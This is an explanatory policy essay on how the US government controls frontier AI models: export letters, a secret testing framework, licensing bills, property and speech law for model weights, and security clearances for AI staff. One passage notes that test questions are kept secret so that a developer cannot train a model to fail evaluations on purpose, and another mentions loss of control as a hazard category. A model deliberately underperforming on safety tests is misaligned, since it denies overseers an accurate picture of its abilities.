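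By then the government was also influencing who received models early. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to organisations that defend important software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mid-July CNBC report that the member lists of both programmes now needed government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but Lutnick's annex and OpenAI's statement are both consistent with their account.

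In early August, the administration finished the framework that the order called for, but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that it was still unpublished. The White House had described it in general terms to a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Civil society groups wrote to ask for the text, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still not public, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with allied governments.

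Secrecy about the test questions is defensible, because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail on purpose and stay below the threshold. Secrecy about the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody has published criteria for this status, and that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no one outside can catch its errors. It proposes that the government's standards agency publish criteria for partners, and that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the NSA's assessments.

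*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. This looks backwards on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could disable Fable on the day the letter arrived. The reason may be legal, since the export rules exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, or commercial, since delaying American open models would help their Chinese competitors. The exemption matters little as long as the strongest American models are closed, but it would let a developer avoid review by publishing a model's weights.

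### Licensing in practice

Despite Section 3(c), think tanks on both the left and the right call the result a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created one, though no single step did. In its account, the June letter served as a threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's "voluntary" restriction two weeks later showed that OpenAI had understood the threat. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

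Officials reply that developers take part by choice and that the letter was a separate response to a particular danger. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

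That answer undermines the claim that the system is voluntary. A developer that releases a powerful model without consulting the government breaks no published rule, but it has good reason to expect a letter like Anthropic's. For the few companies at the frontier, the system works almost like a licensing requirement for releases. It restricts possession much less, because they can still train, store and copy weights without asking anyone.

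The arrangement also lacks the protections that a nuclear licensee has. Part 70 sets out what a fuel company must prove, the NRC must usually warn the company in writing before suspending its licence, and neighbours can often ask for a hearing. Anthropic received no advance criteria and lost its market within hours. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the Center worries more about favouritism, a reasonable concern after the Oppenheimer case.

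### Three bills with a power to block models

Anthropic objected that the letter had no proper legal process behind it. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute "grounded in technical facts". Congress has several drafts of such a law but has passed none.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first serious attempt, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal transparency rules and outside checks. Bullock called it the best federal framework so far but opposed it as written, because it would probably have overridden too many state laws. He also noted that it left unclear what would happen if a developer's precautions proved inadequate. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would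 also override state laws but would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Two rely on independent verification organizations, private assessors that the government would license to check frontier developers.

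| Bill | Approval in advance | Who tests the model | Who can block it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Required before release | Independent verification organizations | The government, by refusing approval | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Government evaluators, before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |
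| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | None, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The government, if it finds a model dangerous | Revised version, without a Republican sponsor |

MONITOR is the closest to a nuclear licence, because a developer could not release a model without the government's explicit approval. It would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. But the approval requirement covers only release, so a developer could train a model like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" and use it internally without permission. A spy could then steal the model's weights before the regulator had examined it.

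The SAFE AI Act would cover that model, since evaluators would test it before the developer's own staff used it. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, less than three months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the lifting of the June controls.

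FRONTIER depends most on the outside assessors. Under the July version, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, an assessor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk had to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In the text that Trahan's office published, the definition covered the "storage" of a model as well as its use, so a badly guarded model file could have counted as a catastrophic risk even if the developer never released the model.

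All three bills would give much of the work to the Commerce Department, whose AI testing centre is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A licensing law would have the same problem unless Congress protected the regulator's independence. It would also be subject to the constitutional limits on requiring a licence to publish. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

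### A hazard scale borrowed from uranium and germs

An unsigned policy paper of November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, names nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems as its models. It mainly proposes a common hazard scale. Federal standards experts, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the agencies would publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, and defence contractors that hid known risks could face penalties. The paper does not propose licensing companies to hold model weights.

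Of the two scales it cites, biosafety levels are the better guide for rating models, because they depend on expert judgement about an organism and the work a laboratory plans to do with it. The Energy Department classifies its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they contain, and a model has no comparable quantity. Officials could follow the biosafety approach by rating a model together with its safeguards and users, which would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at different levels.

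The paper also claims that America does not let companies decide for themselves how to handle deadly pathogens, which is largely untrue except for select agents. The CDC's biosafety levels are guidance, and the select agent rules did not cover the pathogens named on the vials in Reedley. Officials will need a statute if they want the hazard scale to bind a developer that sells nothing to the government.

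### Auditors by 31 December

The administration has meanwhile added a second voluntary arrangement, a safety accord that Trump signed on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. A White House task force called the SI Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord and adopted its own charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

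On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord is not binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of other developers' weights, did not sign it.

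## Who owns the weights, and whether the state could license them

The safety accord does not change the companies' ownership of their weights. The state could choose its terms for nuclear material because it owned the material before it let firms hold it. But companies own their weights, so a government that wanted to license possession would have to put conditions on property that they already use and their customers already depend on.

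### A trade secret that ages

AI companies' property rights in their weights rest mostly on trade secret law. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover inventions specific enough to define in an application, but progress in AI comes largely from better data, more computing power and know-how. Trade secret law protects the weights only while they stay secret. A developer whose weights end up on a public website therefore loses its property right as well as its control, whereas a fuel company still owns uranium that a thief has taken.

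The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to submit confidential data to register their products, and the Court ruled that where the law had guaranteed secrecy, the regulator could not use the data to approve a competitor's product unless the data's owner was compensated.

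Most regulation falls well short of a taking. If a rule leaves an asset with some value, courts ask how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset expectations the owner had reasonably relied on when investing, and how closely it resembles a seizure. A licence that required guards, background checks and records would probably not count as a taking, since the developer could keep selling access to its model. An order to delete the weights would be much easier to challenge, though the government might defend it as a response to an emergency.

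Courts have little precedent. A court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once. That statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it should be struck down. Musser advises lawmakers to copy the pesticide law, which sent disputes over value to arbitration first. A licensing law should also state whether the regulator may later publish what a developer submits.

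If the government seized weights, it would normally owe their market value at the time of the seizure. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points out that frontier models depreciate within months, so the government would pay full price for something it soon had to replace. By contrast, the enriched uranium it took over in 1946 would still work in a reactor today.

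Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the AI companies' stock instead. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that this would probably be an unconstitutional taking too, and the Cato Institute (2026) agrees. Owning shares would let the government vote as a shareholder in a developer, but would not set rules for the cloud companies that hold copies of the developer's weights.

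### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to give in. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use its software anyway under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

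Anthropic held out. It was a $380 billion company at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Lawfare reported that by the Friday the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and turned to the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. A maker of naval reactors could not have done this, because the Navy is its only customer. The June export letter affected Anthropic far more because it cut off the company's other customers.

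The state is also short of expertise. Smith (2024) finds in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that most people who understand machine learning work in industry and universities, and that no federal agency is an obvious choice to run licensing. The Commerce Department has run export controls and model testing, while the Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. Either would have to compete for staff with the companies it regulated.

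Seizing the weights would not close that gap, because training a successor takes skilled staff, who can resign. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if they were told to live in rural North Dakota. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years at a frontier developer, expects that a determined government could rewrite any law in its way, but warns that frontier AI companies are far more temperamental than steel foundries.

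### What each law could reach

A new statute could give the government the broadest powers. Congress could require permission to train, keep, transfer or release a model, but it would have to do so explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that licensing AI is undoubtedly such a question.

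They also worry that rulemaking is too slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a major draft rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can take up to eight months in total, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. By then developers may have replaced the models the agency wrote the rule for. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of these steps, and existing law allows shortcuts for military matters and emergencies.

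Without a new statute, officials would have to rely on narrower existing powers. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed these powers in its 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Its short answer was that they could not support a full licensing system.

The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies, put government orders first and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rule. In theory, officials could also reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met safety conditions, but according to LawAI, no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. The allocation power is a poor fit for weights because anyone who has them can copy them, so they are never scarce.

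Mark and Scher add that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, not to restrict them. LawAI considers that objection weak, at least against reporting duties. I think it is right about reports, but a duty to report falls well short of a licence. An analysis of the February threat, published on the legal website Lawfare, concluded that the Act's reach depended entirely on what the government demanded. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert said that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The Act is also temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so anything based on it depends on further renewals.

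The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that originates wholly or substantially abroad. Officials could use it to require a safety evaluation before developers sell access overseas. But the law exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether weights count as either. The law also would not apply to an American company that kept its weights in the United States and sold only to Americans.

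Export controls have much the same territorial limit, although, as the June letter showed, they can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. An American who copied stolen weights to a server in Ohio would not have exported them. Published software is exempt, so a developer can also avoid the controls by publishing its weights.

The Atomic Energy Act's rule on Restricted Data is the only one of these powers that could make a privately produced file secret from the moment it exists. According to Zhang and Henderson, the weights of an open-weight model may be Restricted Data if users can retrieve nuclear weapons secrets from it, but perhaps only the answers are if a company keeps the weights and filters the answers. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models might struggle to deny having had "reason to believe" the data could injure the country. Zhang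 and Henderson add that the Act may override state laws on the same risk.

LawAI describes how the Energy Department could turn this into a licensing system, by declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data and therefore need a permit. LawAI considers this unlikely, partly because of free-speech challenges. The larger problem is that the rule covers only nuclear information, so a model that could hack a bank or design a pathogen would need no permit.

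### Whether weights are speech

Courts considered a similar question about the 1990s rules that required a licence to export encryption. Daniel Bernstein argued that the rules kept him from teaching and publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as an academic project. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was protected expression. The next year, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is a way of exchanging ideas about programming.

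Companies that publish open weights can argue that they too are sharing work with researchers, who study and modify it. If that argument holds, requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint, meaning a limit imposed on speech before it occurs. Courts are deeply suspicious of such limits.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment protects training algorithms but probably not weights. The Bernstein ruling did not extend to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Weights resemble object code because they instruct a computer and nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, whereas engineers do read and discuss the algorithms. If this is correct, the government could license weights more easily than a paper that explains how to make them. The methods could still spread, which would limit what a licence achieves.

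A language model's function is to produce language, so its function is hard to separate from expression. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with the help of models, so a rule about which models the public may use could also restrict protected speech. A safety test for bioweapon instructions depends on the content of a model's answers, so a court might also require the state to show a compelling reason and draw the rule narrowly.

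The government has met that standard before. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would support limits on models that help make biological weapons, but they also think some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

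The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, model weights or a model's answers are speech. The Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts, and later judges have often upheld rules aimed at what a program does. In 2008, for example, a court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

If a court treated a licence as a limit on speech, the law would need to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The June letter, which gave Anthropic no criteria for approval, would have been hard to defend by that standard. The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on publishing weights and much weaker against rules on how a company guards weights it never meant to publish, because requiring locks and access lists doesn't stop anyone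 from speaking.

### Model, training run, firm or site

Lawmakers would also have to decide what needs a licence. Smith suggests separate licences for different stages, so Microsoft would need one for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers make a case that a large training run is acceptably safe before they start it, as nuclear plant operators must for their plants. Companies that refused would lose access to advanced chips.

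| What needs a licence | What this adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Conditions that match the model's danger | Models that fall below the threshold but are still dangerous |
| Each large training run | A decision before there are any weights to steal | Strong models trained with less computing power |
| The developer as a firm | Staff, trade secrets and unreleased models | Small firms that hold or train dangerous models |
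| Each site that holds a copy | Cloud companies that store other firms' weights | Copies at sites the regulator does not know about |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the firm. Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to be covered. Much of its strength came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from extra computation while it answered.

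A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid that problem but give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Any rule about models must also define when a modified model counts as new, which is difficult when companies modify their models all the time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which they expect would include five to ten American firms. These companies would report regularly on new capabilities and precautions, whatever they called their models. The regulator could also examine how they vet staff and guard their methods, which a rule about models would not cover. US law treats banks similarly because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the firm can endanger the rest. The duties could range from disclosure to nuclear-style site licences, inspections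 and clearances, and the two do not say which they prefer.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already let courts disregard such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier such a split would be obvious. They have no good answer to the other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models made by companies far below the threshold.

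That gap would appear even sooner if the rule covered possession. A small hosting company with a copy of a frontier model might spend almost nothing on research, yet a thief could steal the same weights from it as from the developer. Nuclear licensing avoids this problem because a company needs permission to hold the material, whatever its research budget.

A rule on transfers could cover such companies by letting a developer send unpublished weights only to a site licensed to hold them, as with uranium. This would burden few companies, because ordinary customers receive a model's answers, not its weights. The sender should confirm the licence with the regulator, because GAO's investigators easily bought radioactive material with forged licences. The rule would also forbid open release of any model it covered, and the free-speech objection is strongest against that ban.

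### Weights that the state owns

The state could also own the weights and pay companies to run them. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter, for which several governments shared the costs and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns. He compares the partnership with private projects and a purely American state project, using his own judgement to rank them on seven criteria. The state project comes first for security but last for peace and resistance to misuse, because it would alarm rivals and concentrate power in one government. The allied project comes first on five criteria but last for feasibility.

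Schneier on Security proposes nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if they fail in the market, and then turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state ownership and describes calls for it as a familiar reaction to new technology.

A public product with a billion users would not meet most of the conditions that make naval contracts work. It has many customers, who keep finding new uses for it, and its developer may change the model several times a year, too often for naval-style reviews by letter.

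A reactor also operates behind guards, while a public model must take queries from strangers over the internet. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights.

Contract operation could still work where the government is the only customer, as with classified versions of a model for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or nuclear weapons research. The users would already have clearances, and the model could run on a closed network. The government would own the secret data used for any extra training and could bar the company from using that version for anyone else. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories already work on similar terms, and a version trained on Restricted Data would need this kind of protection in any case.

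The company could still refuse the contract, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It would also keep the commercial weights used to make the classified version, and a spy who stole them would get much of the classified version's capability.

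## Security clearances for AI staff

A company that runs a classified model for the government needs cleared staff, but it decides who may handle the weights of its commercial models. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a brief exception, and it based access on nationality rather than trustworthiness. Whether the government should vet AI staff depends on how much harm insiders do and whether background checks would identify the people likely to do it.

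### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a listening device in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. According to an FBI affidavit reported in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug in the company's San Francisco headquarters* (2026), a hidden camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan checking the device. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, had joined the company in July 2025. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

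Alfozan entered no plea at his first court appearance, and the claim that he planted the device is still an allegation. His motive is even less certain. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said Alfozan was seeking conversations about "super intelligence technology", but the charge is illegal eavesdropping, not espionage. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, Alfozan often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI says it has no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

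Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people said staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. The five people are anonymous, but OpenAI confirms that it has since restricted access to sensitive work, which suggests that too many people had access before.

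These complaints are about access, which a clearance does not narrow. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* drew a similar lesson and called for tighter limits on what employees can access.

### Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese national, of stealing thousands of pages about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres. The Justice Department presented this as a theft for China's benefit in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. His convictions on seven counts of trade secret theft stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI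 secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026) and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Miller (2026) reports a sentence of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

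Prosecutors said that Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began copying its files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. A check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. The same was true of Jonathan Toebbe, who passed every check while he was collecting submarine secrets. Vetting therefore has to continue for as long as a person has access.

### What the companies already do

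OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin (2026) reports this in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced models has a building that other employees cannot enter.

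Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors them for signs of insider risk. In its stock market filing, it also says that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. The hiring shows that the companies take the threat seriously, but outsiders can't tell from it how well their vetting works, because none of the companies publishes how many applicants it rejects or why.

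A company can check an applicant's references and monitor its own computers, but it cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts. An applicant who lies to a company also usually risks only the job, whereas lying to a government investigator is a crime.

### Three grades of vetting

No developer publishes how many employees can reach its weights. Suppose that one has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and 50 can read or move whole weight files. The government could require different checks for each group. The prices and waiting times in the table are rough:

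| | Company check | FBI database check, as for pathogens | Full clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might need it | All 5,000 | The 500 | The 50 |
| Usual wait | Days to weeks | Several weeks | About eight months for Top Secret |
| Cost per person | Up to a few hundred dollars | Little beyond fingerprints and paperwork | About $6,000 |
| Foreign nationals | Eligible | Mostly eligible | Ineligible, with rare exceptions |

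The wait for clearances is a bigger problem than the cost. Clearing the 50 would cost about $300,000, and clearing all 5,000 about $30 million, less than half of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But Top Secret cases took about eight months on average in late 2024, and a new engineer who waited that long could miss an entire generation of models. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most background investigations, says that AI is cutting the checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). However, the official quoted there describes an effort to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a person, so it would be rash to assume that a whole clearance will soon take hours.

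The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the government's hiring and clearance procedures are also too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis.

A citizenship requirement would exclude far more people than any background investigation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That is an upper limit on the share who could not apply, because many have since become citizens. If the 50 people with access to weights had the same background, at most 35 would be ineligible. If half of those 35 had become citizens, 17 or 18 would be ineligible, about a third of the team.

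The database check has the opposite weakness. It excludes people by nationality only if they come from a country listed as a sponsor of terrorism. Neither China nor Saudi Arabia is on that list, so Ding and Alfozan would presumably both have passed. A full clearance would have kept both men out because they were foreigners, but it would also have excluded all their honest foreign colleagues and admitted an American like Toebbe.

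Citizens with a clearance must report certain foreign contacts for as long as they hold it, and the government keeps checking their records between investigations. A cleared employee who hid an approach from a foreign royal would be breaking a rule even if nobody could prove theft.

But commercial weights are not classified, so a closer precedent is the U authorisation for people who could steal uranium. Congress could create a similar authorisation for people with access to weights and set its own rules on which foreigners qualify. It should cover staff at developers, cloud companies and any other firms that hold copies. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak of one of its models on a customer's employee, whom checks on Mistral's own staff would not have covered.

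### Khawam and Schnabel's tiers

Khawam and Schnabel want to match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. They start from the technology control plan, a document in which a company sets out who may use export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreigners lawfully.

Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. For those who query unreleased models, or test whether the models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, reviewers would also examine foreign connections, including regular travel, business ties and links to foreign officials. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and be subject to continuous vetting. Reviewers would consider foreign influence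 and money troubles, as they do for security clearances, but nationality alone would not disqualify anyone.

Khawam and Schnabel would also have companies log employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs. In most industries, logging which files an employee opened is enough, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

California law is an obstacle to vetting AI staff. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background, the applicant has a right to ask for the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. The presidential memorandum of 5 June offers AI companies government help with vetting. Khawam and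 Schnabel propose a plan under which the government could keep the sensitive file and send the company only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

That solution disadvantages the employee. A company that received an unfavourable recommendation would probably follow it, and the employee could not answer evidence that neither the employee nor the company had seen. Oppenheimer at least had a hearing, although his lawyers could not see all of the evidence either.

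Judging people by their contacts may also make nationality a criterion again. Someone with parents in Shanghai, for example, has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China. During the first Trump administration's "China Initiative", prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud but dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). Reviewers would need to treat family ties as a reason to ask further questions, not as grounds for refusal.

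Khawam and Schnabel concede that vetting will not settle every case. Some Chinese employees would still need individual export licences and could not do the controlled work while they waited. Companies might have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons tests entirely, because US policy is to refuse licences for military technical data. These restrictions would still be much narrower than barring all foreigners from frontier models, which The Information says officials considered before the June executive order.

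### The NSA's plan for cryptography

The first attempt to require clearances for a field of AI research concerns cryptography rather than model weights. On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Under the proposals, the agency would also see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries the Reuters report, attributes these details to two unnamed people. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

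The two sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption. On 2 December the NSA and US technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed.

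OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. But Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

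Soghoian's objection is a persuasive argument against permanent control. Clearances could protect a company's weights for longer than they could protect discoveries, because anyone with a good enough model can find a mathematical weakness, but they would need a copy of the weights to use them. A short delay in publishing a weakness could still be valuable if it gave banks and websites time to change their encryption. The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging how much time they need, because it also breaks codes and could use the weakness before others had fixed it.

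### Talent, dissent and political pressure

A broad clearance rule could send researchers to rivals. China's government programmes recruit AI researchers, including researchers with no ties to the country, and anyone who cannot get a clearance in California can look for work in London or Toronto. Experience with the pathogen laws does not show how large the loss would be, because the higher turnover that Dias and colleagues found among anthrax and Ebola researchers may have come from a funding boom.

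Supporters of vetting can reply that only people with access to a model's complete weights need the deepest check. If developers followed RAND's advice to keep that group small, the check would affect few researchers. An engineer who failed it, or could not apply, would lose access to the weights but keep the job. This answer works for weights but not for much other sensitive information. Ding took documents about data centres and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations, neither of which requires access to weights.

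Clearances may also deter staff from warning the public. People with clearances sign lifelong promises to protect classified information and can be imprisoned for breaking them. The five people who described OpenAI's security to Reuters might have kept quiet if the government had classified the details. Even an employee who knew only unclassified facts might fear losing a clearance their career depended on.

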